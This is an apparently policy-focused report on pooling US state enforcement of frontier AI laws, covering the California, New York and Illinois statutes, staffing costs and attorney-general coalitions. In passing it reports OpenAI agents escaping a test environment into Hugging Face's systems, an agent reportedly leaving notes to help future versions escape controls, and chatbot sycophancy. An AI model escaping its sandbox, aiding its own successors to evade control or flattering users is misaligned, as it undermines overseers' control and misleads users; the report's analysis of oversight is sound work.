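# Pooling State Enforcement to Oversee Advanced AI

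## State enforcers, advanced AI and the ways states can pool effort

In the United States, both the states and the federal government make and enforce laws on how companies treat the public. Since 2025, three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws aimed at the most capable AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Officials in other states have begun to investigate AI companies under older, more general statutes. To determine whether a company broke either kind of law, officials may have to find out what a very complicated system can do, and few state offices employ anyone able to do that.

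States have dealt with this kind of difficulty in other industries by pooling their effort. They share investigators, evidence, experts or legal texts, so that one piece of work serves several states. These arrangements differ a good deal in what they cost and what they can do. To judge them, readers need to know who enforces state law, what powers those enforcers have, and what the new AI laws require of companies.

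### The state attorney general

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in most states. The office advises state agencies, defends the state in court, and can investigate and sue companies on the state's behalf.

States usually bring cases against technology companies under consumer protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. The wording and tests vary by state, but roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to their choice, and unfair if it does them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. These statutes apply to AI without amendment because they are not written for any particular technology. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Benesch, reports that the Texas attorney general investigated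 a healthcare technology company in 2024 over allegedly false and misleading claims about a generative AI product. Attorneys general can also use civil rights and privacy law, and an old power to sue on behalf of residents generally, known as *parens patriae*. In April 2026 the Florida attorney general went further and opened a criminal investigation into an AI company over its chatbot's part in a violent incident.

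Benesch describes state attorneys general as the country's leading AI enforcers, quicker than federal agencies and under electoral pressure to act. The firm advises companies that could face such enforcement, so it has some reason to stress the danger. Still, its examples support the narrower point that an attorney general can act without waiting for an AI statute.

Before deciding whether there is a case, an attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand. This legally binding order can require a company to hand over documents such as internal test results and emails, answer written questions, and have its engineers testify under oath. In most states, a company can ask a court to narrow a demand it considers too broad, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses to comply.

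A demand of this kind yields what a company has written down and what its people know. State enforcers must still make sense of the answer, and a lawyer without technical help may not notice that the crucial test is missing from ten thousand pages of evaluation logs. If the developer never ran that test, the demand cannot produce its results.

### Audits and investigations

An audit is a planned check of a company or system against a stated standard, and it happens whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The Illinois law, for instance, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

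An investigation is an inquiry into a suspected breach of law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An inquiry by California's attorney general into whether the allegation is true and amounts to a breach would be an investigation.

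Audits and investigations of suspected violations make different demands on a state, so a pooled arrangement that suits one may handle the other poorly. Audits are scheduled, so an office can budget for them and hire people who do little else. Suspicions arise without notice, the company has every reason to contest them, and the experts' findings may have to withstand cross-examination in court.

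### What the three frontier AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, becoming law on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. New York's counterpart is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

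Two versions of New York's law are in circulation. The legislature passed the first in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that a second bill would change it. The second bill repeals the original article and replaces it with one much closer to California's. Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some later summaries missed the signing. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, compares the right text but describes it as still awaiting votes. Everything below refers to the amended Act.

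The three laws share most of their definitions, almost word for word. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws address "catastrophic risk," which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping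 the control of its developer or user.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the state's Empire AI consortium | Same thresholds |
| Published safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same duty, with the description to be "in detail" | Same duty as California, from 1 January 2028 |
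| Incident reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
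| Administering agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which consults the attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except the framework and audit duties (1 January 2028) |

All three laws centre on a safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it approaches ten matters. These include how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it then responds, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A developer can be punished for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it. But the legislatures left the framework's substance to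 the developer, so one that promises little has few commitments it could breach.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. If a developer blacks out part of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator should be able to obtain it with a civil investigative demand.

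New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. California's SB 53 has no such charge. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and registration is due by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or breaches, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

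A critical safety incident, the event that starts the reporting deadline, is defined more narrowly than its name suggests. The definition has four branches. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, afterwards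 asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois use the same four branches, so their shorter deadlines would not by themselves have led to a report.

In California and New York, the agency that receives incident reports is separate from the office that sues. Illinois developers must report to both the agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can go to court for the main penalties, which apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under these Acts. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York is building up both offices. The administering office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI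 oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and in November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

None of the three Acts expressly empowers the administering agency to test a model or inspect a developer's premises. The agencies receive and review documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. That seems right, and perhaps understated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology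 that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Even if it is, there remains the question of who will read the disclosures and whether they would notice a false one, since a false statement that a model cannot help build a weapon looks much the same on paper as a true one.

The three states also cannot all freely share the reports they receive with each other. New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include another state. California and Illinois may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means the state's own agencies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.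 Given the wording of the statutes, New York would be well placed to send reports, but California and Illinois might need an amendment or a generous reading of their statutes to do the same.

### Five ways to pool effort

A coalition, also called a multistate, is a group of attorneys general who investigate or sue a company together, each under their own state's law. One or more lead states do most of the work and negotiate for the rest.

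In a joint examination, several state regulators examine a company once, either together or through a team that acts for all of them, instead of each examining it separately. Tax, banking and insurance regulators already do this.

A shared technical office would give several states' enforcers one team of technologists, technical experts who work on cases alongside the lawyers. The team would stay in place between cases, and no state would have to recruit a full team of its own.

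States can also pass matching laws, sometimes by adopting a uniform or model law, a text written for many states to pass in the same or similar words. Matching laws do not provide experts, but they let several states rely on the same technical finding. The near-identical definitions in California, New York and Illinois may already make this possible.

An interstate compact is a binding agreement among states that each member's legislature enacts. It can create a joint agency with its own staff and powers, but only after every member has passed the same text.

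States can combine these forms, all of which can operate only where federal law leaves room. Benesch mentions a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general who sent a joint letter to major AI companies about the safety of children, which shows that many states can act together. But writing a letter doesn't require anyone who can test a model. It is harder to bring together enough expertise to examine an advanced AI system, so each arrangement should be judged by whether it can do that.

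## Estimating the expertise needed and the expertise states have

To judge whether pooling is worthwhile, a state needs to know roughly how many suitable people enforcement offices employ and how many an examination would require. Both numbers are uncertain because offices seldom publish headcounts for their technology units and estimates of the work vary by a factor of ten or more. But the gap between the two numbers is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

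### What enforcement offices employ now

In November 2025, the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reported on whether the state attorney general's office could enforce technology law. JCOTS's *Government Organizational Structure* (2025) lists about 585 full-time staff in the office, across 27 sections. A consumer privacy unit of two attorneys and two other staff handles cases against large technology companies. Three attorneys and three staff work on computer crime, and six more attorneys advise state agencies on buying technology. Sections typically have posts ranging from senior attorney to legal secretary, but none for technical specialists.

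JCOTS recommended a new technology unit of 11 posts, at $1,247,479 a year in salaries and benefits. The unit would have five attorneys, two investigators, a paralegal, a legal secretary, someone to handle dispute resolution and one technologist. The technologist's salary would be $110,000, or $146,300 with benefits, which is about 12 per cent of the unit's cost. That one person would advise on privacy, cybersecurity, machine learning and any other subject that came up.

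Colorado's attorney general, whose office employs about 750 people, set up a unit of this type in January 2025. The Technology and Privacy Protection Unit has places for three attorneys, a cybersecurity fellow and a technologist. Six months later the office was still recruiting the technologist. The advertised job, which JCOTS reprinted as a model for Virginia, calls for eight years' experience in technology research, technology policy, software engineering or security, or a quantitative degree and four years of experience. The technologist would support attorneys in three units, covering privacy, consumer credit and antitrust, and help them draft better-targeted civil investigative demands. AI is one of many subjects listed, along with online advertising and app development, so someone could do this job very well without ever having tested a frontier model. Colorado's office told JCOTS that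 Oregon, Massachusetts and Delaware had also hired a technologist each.

New York has gone further, at least on paper. In November 2026, Attorney General James announced an enforcement unit called ASSET (AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency). Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to investigations across the whole office. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, and will cover digital scams. Fox-Sowell gives no headcount. The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. Spangler reported that the first full-time hire at DIGIT, the separate office that administers the RAISE Act, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security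 company. Lawyers are sensible first hires for an office that must write rules and bring cases, but neither appointment adds anyone who can test a model.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), which carried the interview, gives no headcount. In 2025, a bill called SB 69 would have required the state's Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, to build up AI expertise. The department told legislators that this would take 28 posts and some outside consultants, at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, and that it could not do the work without extra money, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The committee held the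 bill back on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 69*.

Those 28 posts would have been spread over civil, criminal, legal and administrative divisions, so only some would have gone to technologists. They would also have been a very small part of the department, for which the governor's budget proposed 6,093 positions in 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's budget adviser. The department already has work for technologists. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). To win, his lawyers will presumably have to show what adequate safeguards would have looked like, and OpenAI can call its own engineers to dispute their account.

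Fox-Sowell reports that a November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers found at least 46 states with someone in charge of AI initiatives, though 56 per cent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 per cent named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. Chief information officers manage the technology that state governments themselves use, so their answers concern how well agencies can adopt and manage AI. A state could do that badly while its attorney general had an excellent investigative team, or the reverse. The survey matters for enforcement mainly because it suggests that an attorney general who is short of experts will have trouble borrowing any from elsewhere in the same government.

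### How many people an examination needs

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They studied nine industries in which somebody already audits risky products or systems. For most, they counted the regulator's audit staff and divided by the industry's revenue in billions of dollars. They then multiplied by 25, because they put the American advanced AI industry's revenue at $25 billion a year. The table gives five of their comparisons.

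| Comparison | Regulator's audit staff | Revenue base | Staff per $1 billion | Range for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.54 | 100–200 |
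| Credit ratings | 30 | $160.8 billion | 0.19 | under 30 |

Stein and colleagues argue that advanced AI resembles the nuclear, aviation and medical device industries because its risks are severe and poorly understood, the information involved is sensitive, and a few companies dominate. In such industries the regulator tends to do the auditing itself and employs more people. They conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

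The nuclear figure, the highest of the five, is also the weakest. Its revenue base is the market for cybersecurity products at nuclear plants, which is tiny compared with what the plants earn from electricity, so the resulting ratio is huge. The ratio is also miscalculated. The inputs listed, 36 staff and $0.36 billion, give 100 staff per billion, not 66.67, which would raise the top estimate further. To reach 1,822 for aviation, Stein and colleagues assumed that the Federal Aviation Administration divides its staff evenly among the tasks in its workforce plan. But many of those staff oversee airlines and pilots, whereas the $63 billion covers only the making of commercial aircraft.

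Revenue is a poor guide to workload. If AI companies' revenue doubled to $50 billion while the same few developers released the same number of models, the method would double the estimated number of auditors, even though there would be nothing more to audit. Stein and colleagues concede this and call their figures rough first approximations. The $25 billion figure is also from 2024, and the industry has grown a good deal since. I would therefore not base a budget on any row of the table. The medical device and aviation rows are at least based on large, long-established inspectorates, and they suggest that direct public auditing of a whole industry takes hundreds of people.

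For a second estimate in the same work, based on the tasks involved, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profit evaluators how many people it would take to audit one new model or major update. They asked about current practice and about what would be appropriate in one to three years if the risks proved high. For the second case, the specialists estimated that running automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, would take one to three people a week. They estimated that expert red-teaming, in which specialists in fields such as biological weapons try to get dangerous help from a model, would take 10 to 100 people a month. They gave the same estimate for tests of whether the model can act on its own or deceive, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects on society.

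The model evaluation tasks add up to roughly 47 to 429 person-months per model, or four to 36 years of one person's work. Summing the low ends and the high ends exaggerates the spread, since the tasks would not all take their shortest or longest time at once. A team of 50 has 600 person-months in a year, before subtracting holidays. By these estimates, it could fully evaluate about 12 models a year at best and one at worst.

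States may not need to do all of that. Under the frontier AI laws, they mostly receive documents, and the specialists thought that judging evidence someone else had collected would take three to 20 people a month per model. An office that judged one model a month would keep three to 20 people busy all year. A pool of states could staff that office, but almost no single state could. Relying on evidence collected by others also requires the developer to have run the right tests.

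The mix of staff differs as much as the number. At the Food and Drug Administration, more than 70 per cent of the people on auditing teams are technical specialists. In Virginia's proposed unit the share would be one in 11, and in Colorado's it is one in five. An attorney general's office does a different job from an inspectorate. In a comparison by Van Loo, reproduced by Stein and colleagues, monitoring staff make up 98 per cent of monitors and lawyers combined at the Food and Drug Administration and 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law much as attorneys general do. States that want to examine AI systems regularly would be asking offices that resemble the Federal Trade Commission to do some of the Food and Drug Administration's kind of work.

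When the European Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms, it advertised for 50 people, 40 of them lawyers, data scientists, technology specialists and policy staff. Fox-Sowell notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That is 80 times the cost of Virginia's proposed unit, though some of the money would go on computing and Congress has not passed the bill.

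### What fifty technologists would cost

If all 50 states copied Virginia's plan, they would together spend about $62 million a year and employ 50 technologists, each working alone. The technologists would account for only $7.3 million of that (50 × $146,300), which a pool could spend on one team instead.

The pool probably could not hire 50 people of the kind it needed. To estimate the cost of auditors' skills, Stein and colleagues collected average private-sector salaries in 2024. For a deep learning engineer, someone who builds the type of model at issue, one salary website listed $150,000 and another $182,000. With benefits at Virginia's rate of 33 per cent, each engineer would cost $199,500 or about $242,000. The pool's budget would cover 36 engineers at the lower figure or 30 at the higher.

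These are averages for ordinary engineers two years ago. A senior evaluator has to invent tests for abilities nobody has measured before and defend the results against a company's experts. If such a person earned twice the higher average, $364,000, the budget would cover 15. That multiple is an assumption, and a real staffing plan should instead use current offers from AI developers and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Whatever the exact salary, using state pay to estimate the size of the team greatly overstates how many people the budget would cover.

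The cost of a post also varies by state. California's estimate for SB 69 comes to $250,000 a post, a figure inflated by the consultants. But the same department asked in May 2026 for $4.1 million to hire 16 people for antitrust cases, or about $256,000 each (Eichelberger, 2026). The average post in Virginia's proposed unit costs $113,000, so $7.3 million pays for about 29 posts at California's rates and 64 at Virginia's. If members of a pool contributed staff time, an hour from California would cost more than twice as much as an hour from Virginia, and members would have to agree how to count it.

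### When pooling saves money

Much of the work of examining an AI system is learning how the developer trained it, what its tests measure, where the records are and which claims matter. If ten states examine the same system separately, each must do this work. A pool does it once, but its members must then spend time agreeing on scope, settling who may see what, and fitting one set of findings to different statutes. Virginia's office told JCOTS that differences between states' legal frameworks can slow or complicate joint efforts.

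Let *L* be the cost of learning a system, *n* the number of states and *c* the coordination cost for each member. Working separately costs *nL*. Pooling costs *L + cn*. Pooling is cheaper as long as

*c < L(1 − 1/n)*.

Pooling saves two states effort only if coordination (*c*) takes each of them less than half the effort of learning the system alone (*L*). With ten states, the limit rises to nine-tenths. If *c* stays fixed as the group grows, each additional state saves a further *L − c*, so a pool that saves effort will still do so as it grows.

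In practice *c* may well rise, because each new member is another party for the others to consult. Suppose learning a system takes 12 person-months. In one pool, members deal only with a lead state, which takes one person-month each. In another, every pair of states must coordinate directly, which takes half a person-month per pair. The table shows the total person-months each arrangement requires.

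| States | Working separately | Pool with a lead state | Pool in which every pair deals directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 22 | 34.5 |
| 25 | 300 | 37 | 162 |
| 48 | 576 | 60 | 576 |

When every pair of states coordinates directly, pooling saves the most effort with 24 or 25 states. After that, each new member adds more work than it saves, and at 48 states pooling takes as much effort as working separately. A lead state avoids this by reducing the number of conversations. The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. Direct pooling stops saving effort when the number of states, *n*, reaches twice the effort of learning divided by the effort of coordinating each pair.

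The comparison overstates the savings from pooling because it assumes that every state would otherwise have examined the system alone, and most would not have. An office without a technologist saves no work by joining a pool if it was never going to do the review. Suppose only California, New York and Illinois would have acted. Their separate reviews would take 36 person-months, while a pool of *n* members with a lead state would take *12 + n*, so a pool with more than 24 members would take more work than the three reviews it replaces. It may still be worth having, since the other members would gain findings that they could not have produced themselves, but its supporters should then defend it as a way to extend oversight rather than to save labor.

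A pool becomes more efficient the longer it stays together. States must learn a new system whenever a developer releases a substantially different model, but they need to do some coordination work, such as negotiating a confidentiality agreement, only once for many examinations. How states would govern and pay for such a team is a separate matter.

### The supply of experts and the use of AI tools

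Pooling lets more states use the same experts but does not create new ones. A shared team would recruit from the same small group as AI developers, federal agencies and independent evaluators, and if it hired an engineer from New York's new unit, the states would have no more experts in total. Pooling might reduce competition for hires, since ten offices sharing one specialist would not each need to recruit their own. It might also attract people who would turn down Colorado's job, because working full time on frontier models with colleagues is more appealing than being the only technical person in an office of lawyers.

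Increasing the supply of experts means training people, which takes years. SB 69 would have let California's Department of Justice train existing staff as well as recruit, and would have had it work with universities. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a list of accredited experts in universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, to call on when demand rises. That would help with investigations, although many of the best candidates will have worked for the company under investigation or hope to work there.

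AI tools could do more in the short run. The specialists gave their estimates in early 2024, when AI systems could do far less of this work. Current systems can search large collections of documents, write and run test code, and try thousands of variations on a prompt. An enforcement office could use one to look for gaps in a developer's test records, and a small team could use one to attempt red-teaming that once required dozens of people. The estimate of 47 to 429 person-months may therefore be much too high today.

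The most capable AI tools come from the companies that states would be examining, so an office might have to use a developer's model to investigate that developer, or give one company's confidential documents to a rival's system. Someone must also be able to explain the result in court and show why the test was fair. An office using these tools would therefore need senior experts, who are the hardest to hire, and would have less of the routine work through which junior staff might gain that expertise.

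Making systems easier to learn also weakens the financial case for pooling. If AI tools cut the work of learning a system from 12 person-months to three and coordination costs stayed the same, the pool in which every pair of states deals directly would stop saving money at 12 states instead of 48. The pool that replaces three separate reviews would break even at six members instead of 24. Large pools would then need to keep their coordination costs very low or offer members something that a small unit with good tools could not provide, such as an expert witness.

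## Forming and running an attorney general coalition

Any two attorneys general can form a coalition by agreeing to work on the same matter. No statute sets the procedure, and no outsider has to approve the members. At a December 2022 conference of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), officials from Illinois and Tennessee stressed that each state joins voluntarily and can leave at any time, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the session, *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. A coalition therefore depends on what its members agree among themselves and what they can get the target company to accept.

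The investigation of OpenAI that became public in June 2026 illustrates the procedure, though outsiders know only parts of it. On 12 June, New York Attorney General Letitia James served the company with a subpoena, a binding order for documents that works much like a civil investigative demand. The Wall Street Journal first reported the investigation, and Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) confirmed it through its own source. OpenAI acknowledged the subpoena the next day. New York and Colorado are among the lead states, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, citing the New York Times. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported that the Associated Press had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and received no reply.

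The number of states in the investigation is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, puts it at 42, but Reuters gave no number and the Associated Press wrote only of "several states". The figure may come from a December 2025 warning letter to AI companies, which 42 attorneys general signed, according to *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*. Neither the coalition nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026, so the investigation is probably still open.

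### How a coalition starts

Most coalitions begin among staff. Assistant attorneys general compare notes on weekly calls and at conferences until something prompts them to act, such as a run of complaints, a whistleblower or a news story. A state may also start alone, discover that a practice affects customers nationwide and invite others to join, according to Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide by lawyers who defend companies. Before sending a formal demand, staff often read complaints, study the company's advertising and pose as customers.

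Posing as a chatbot customer costs little, so small offices can do it as well as large ones. An investigator can open an account, claim to be 13 and record the replies. But this method works only on products the public can use, so it would not have uncovered the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, which involved an unreleased model.

The first state must then decide whom to invite. *Multistate Advocacy*, a set of law-school teaching materials from Open Casebook, includes a hypothetical case by Peter Brann. In it, New Hampshire's two-person consumer division obtains a damning email from a large online retailer but cannot afford to review the rest of the documents. The division could sue anyway, hire a private law firm, or bring in other states, either all of them or only a few. A large group has more bargaining power, and the company has more reason to settle with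 it because one negotiation resolves most of the claims. But a large group also includes offices that will do no work and perhaps some that are friendly to the company.

Public letters help show which attorneys general are interested. In August 2025, the attorneys general of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led a group of 44 that sent a letter on child safety to companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta (NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025)). But signing takes an office an hour or two, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that the same states would lend staff to an investigation.

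A state can free ride by joining a coalition and contributing nothing, since it may still share in a settlement while the lead state pays to learn how the AI system works. The coalition could divide the money by hours worked, but that would favour offices that already have staff to spare. It may do better to ask each small member to do one defined task, such as interviewing local complainants, running test accounts or reviewing a batch of documents.

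### Lead states and the executive committee

States generally volunteer to lead. In a large coalition, several of them form an executive committee, which plans the investigation, deals with the company and reports to the other members. The best lead states have experienced staff, a strong consumer protection statute and good working relationships with other offices.

States that volunteer for a coalition's committee can have motives besides enforcement. In Brann's hypothetical, Arizona joins the committee after showing little interest in earlier consumer cases, possibly because members recover investigative costs and legal fees. Ohio, the retailer's home state, also joins, and its new chief deputy tells the others she hopes the investigation will not become a "witch-hunt" against a prominent local company. A former Arizona attorney general who now works for the retailer then calls his old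 colleagues to ask for a meeting. The members have to decide whether Ohio should hear their strategy and whether Arizona must tell them about the call. A coalition should settle both points in writing before it discusses anything sensitive.

Companies also try to influence which state leads. The Reuters guide advises that a company may benefit from a lead state with more expertise or a more pragmatic approach, but warns that states may react badly if they notice the attempt. A lead with technical knowledge is valuable to the states even if the company prefers it, because an informed investigator can drop pointless requests and press the important ones.

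Few states could plausibly lead an AI coalition, because few attorney general offices employ even one technologist. New York and Colorado both have specialist units, but if the other states rely on them, the investigation will follow those two states' priorities and will stall if either loses a key employee. California, the home state of OpenAI and several of its rivals, is large enough to lead, but it brought its own suit against OpenAI in November 2026. A coalition can depend less on any one state by giving a second state a full copy of the evidence and having that state's staff attend every technical meeting.

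Elections create a similar risk. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, reaches his term limit in January 2027, so one of the two known lead states will have a new attorney general while the OpenAI investigation is probably still under way. A new attorney general can withdraw, demand a tougher settlement or move staff to other work. Career lawyers usually provide continuity, and a written plan of what each state has agreed to do makes it harder for a commitment to lapse unnoticed.

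### Confidentiality and common-interest agreements

Members need a common-interest agreement to protect their own work and a separate agreement to protect the company's documents. A lawyer who shows a privileged memo to an outsider normally loses the privilege, so an opponent may be able to obtain the memo. The common-interest rule makes an exception for parties that share a legal interest, so New York's lawyers could send Colorado's a candid assessment of the case without making it available to OpenAI. Courts apply the rule differently from state to state. New York's highest court ruled in 2016 that it covers only communications about pending or reasonably anticipated litigation, so states working under New York law should record early on that they expect a lawsuit.

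Keeping the company's documents confidential is harder. Every state has a public-records law that lets people request documents held by government offices, and the exemptions for investigations vary widely. If 40 states hold copies of an internal report, a journalist or a competitor can request it in whichever state has the weakest exemption. A confidentiality agreement cannot override a statute, but it can require a state to claim every available exemption and to warn the company of a request in time for it to go to court.

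For stronger protection, a lead state could keep the only copies of documents and let other members read them on a secure system. This limits the number of offices that can leak a document, although some states' laws may treat documents their staff have used as public records wherever they are stored. The coalition could also withhold the most sensitive material from members whose laws cannot protect it, but those members would then have to decide whether to sue or settle based on a colleague's summary.

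A leak of an advanced AI developer's files could harm people outside the company, because the files may include test results showing how a model helped with a biological weapon, or details of unfixed software flaws. A sensible agreement would let a few named technologists read such files, possibly on the developer's premises, and specify what they may report to everyone else.

The officials at the 2022 conference listed lengthy confidentiality talks among the main reasons that coalitions move slowly, along with differences in state law, the volume of documents, delay by defence lawyers and disputes among the states. States could shorten the confidentiality talks by agreeing standard terms before any case arises, as the members of a consortium of state privacy regulators have done for their own work.

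### Demands to the company

One state in a coalition can issue a demand for the group, or each member can issue its own. A single demand avoids duplicate work, but only the issuing state can readily enforce it in court, and that state's law determines what it may share. In the OpenAI investigation, New York issued the subpoena.

Its subjects included advertising, the ways OpenAI keeps people using its products, its treatment of personal and medical data, its dealings with children and older people, and its internal policies. The Wall Street Journal's list, quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), also includes "deep learning models" and "model sycophancy". Deep learning is the method behind all of OpenAI's main products, so a request about "deep learning models" could mean almost anything from a product description to training records. Sycophancy is a model's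 tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It fits a consumer protection case well, since a company that knew its chatbot flattered distressed users but advertised it as trustworthy might have deceived them.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* describes the subpoena as a step to gather information rather than an accusation. Because the subpoena is broad, the states can follow what they find, but the company can also bargain over what it provides. Companies typically offer to deliver the easy documents first, limit the search to certain employees and dates, and answer some questions in writing instead of handing over files. A technologist can help at this stage by identifying the files the coalition must have. For sycophancy, these would include the company's internal measurements of it, the training changes that affected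 it, and any discussion of whether fixing it would reduce use of the product.

Other states approached OpenAI separately after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| | Coalition subpoena | Joint letter | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 June 2026 | 3 August 2026 | Announced 24 August 2026 |
| States | New York and others; full membership not public | 15 attorneys general | Alabama alone |
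| Main subject | Effects of OpenAI's products on users | The Hugging Face intrusion and the safety of OpenAI's testing | Whether OpenAI's safeguards breached Alabama's consumer protection laws |
| Legal effect | OpenAI must respond or challenge it | Puts OpenAI on notice to keep records | OpenAI must respond or challenge it |

In the joint letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the 15 officials asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These covered the unreleased model, earlier intrusions, employees' safety concerns and notes that an agent had reportedly left to help future versions of itself escape the company's controls. They also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and warned that a court could penalise the company for failing to keep the records.

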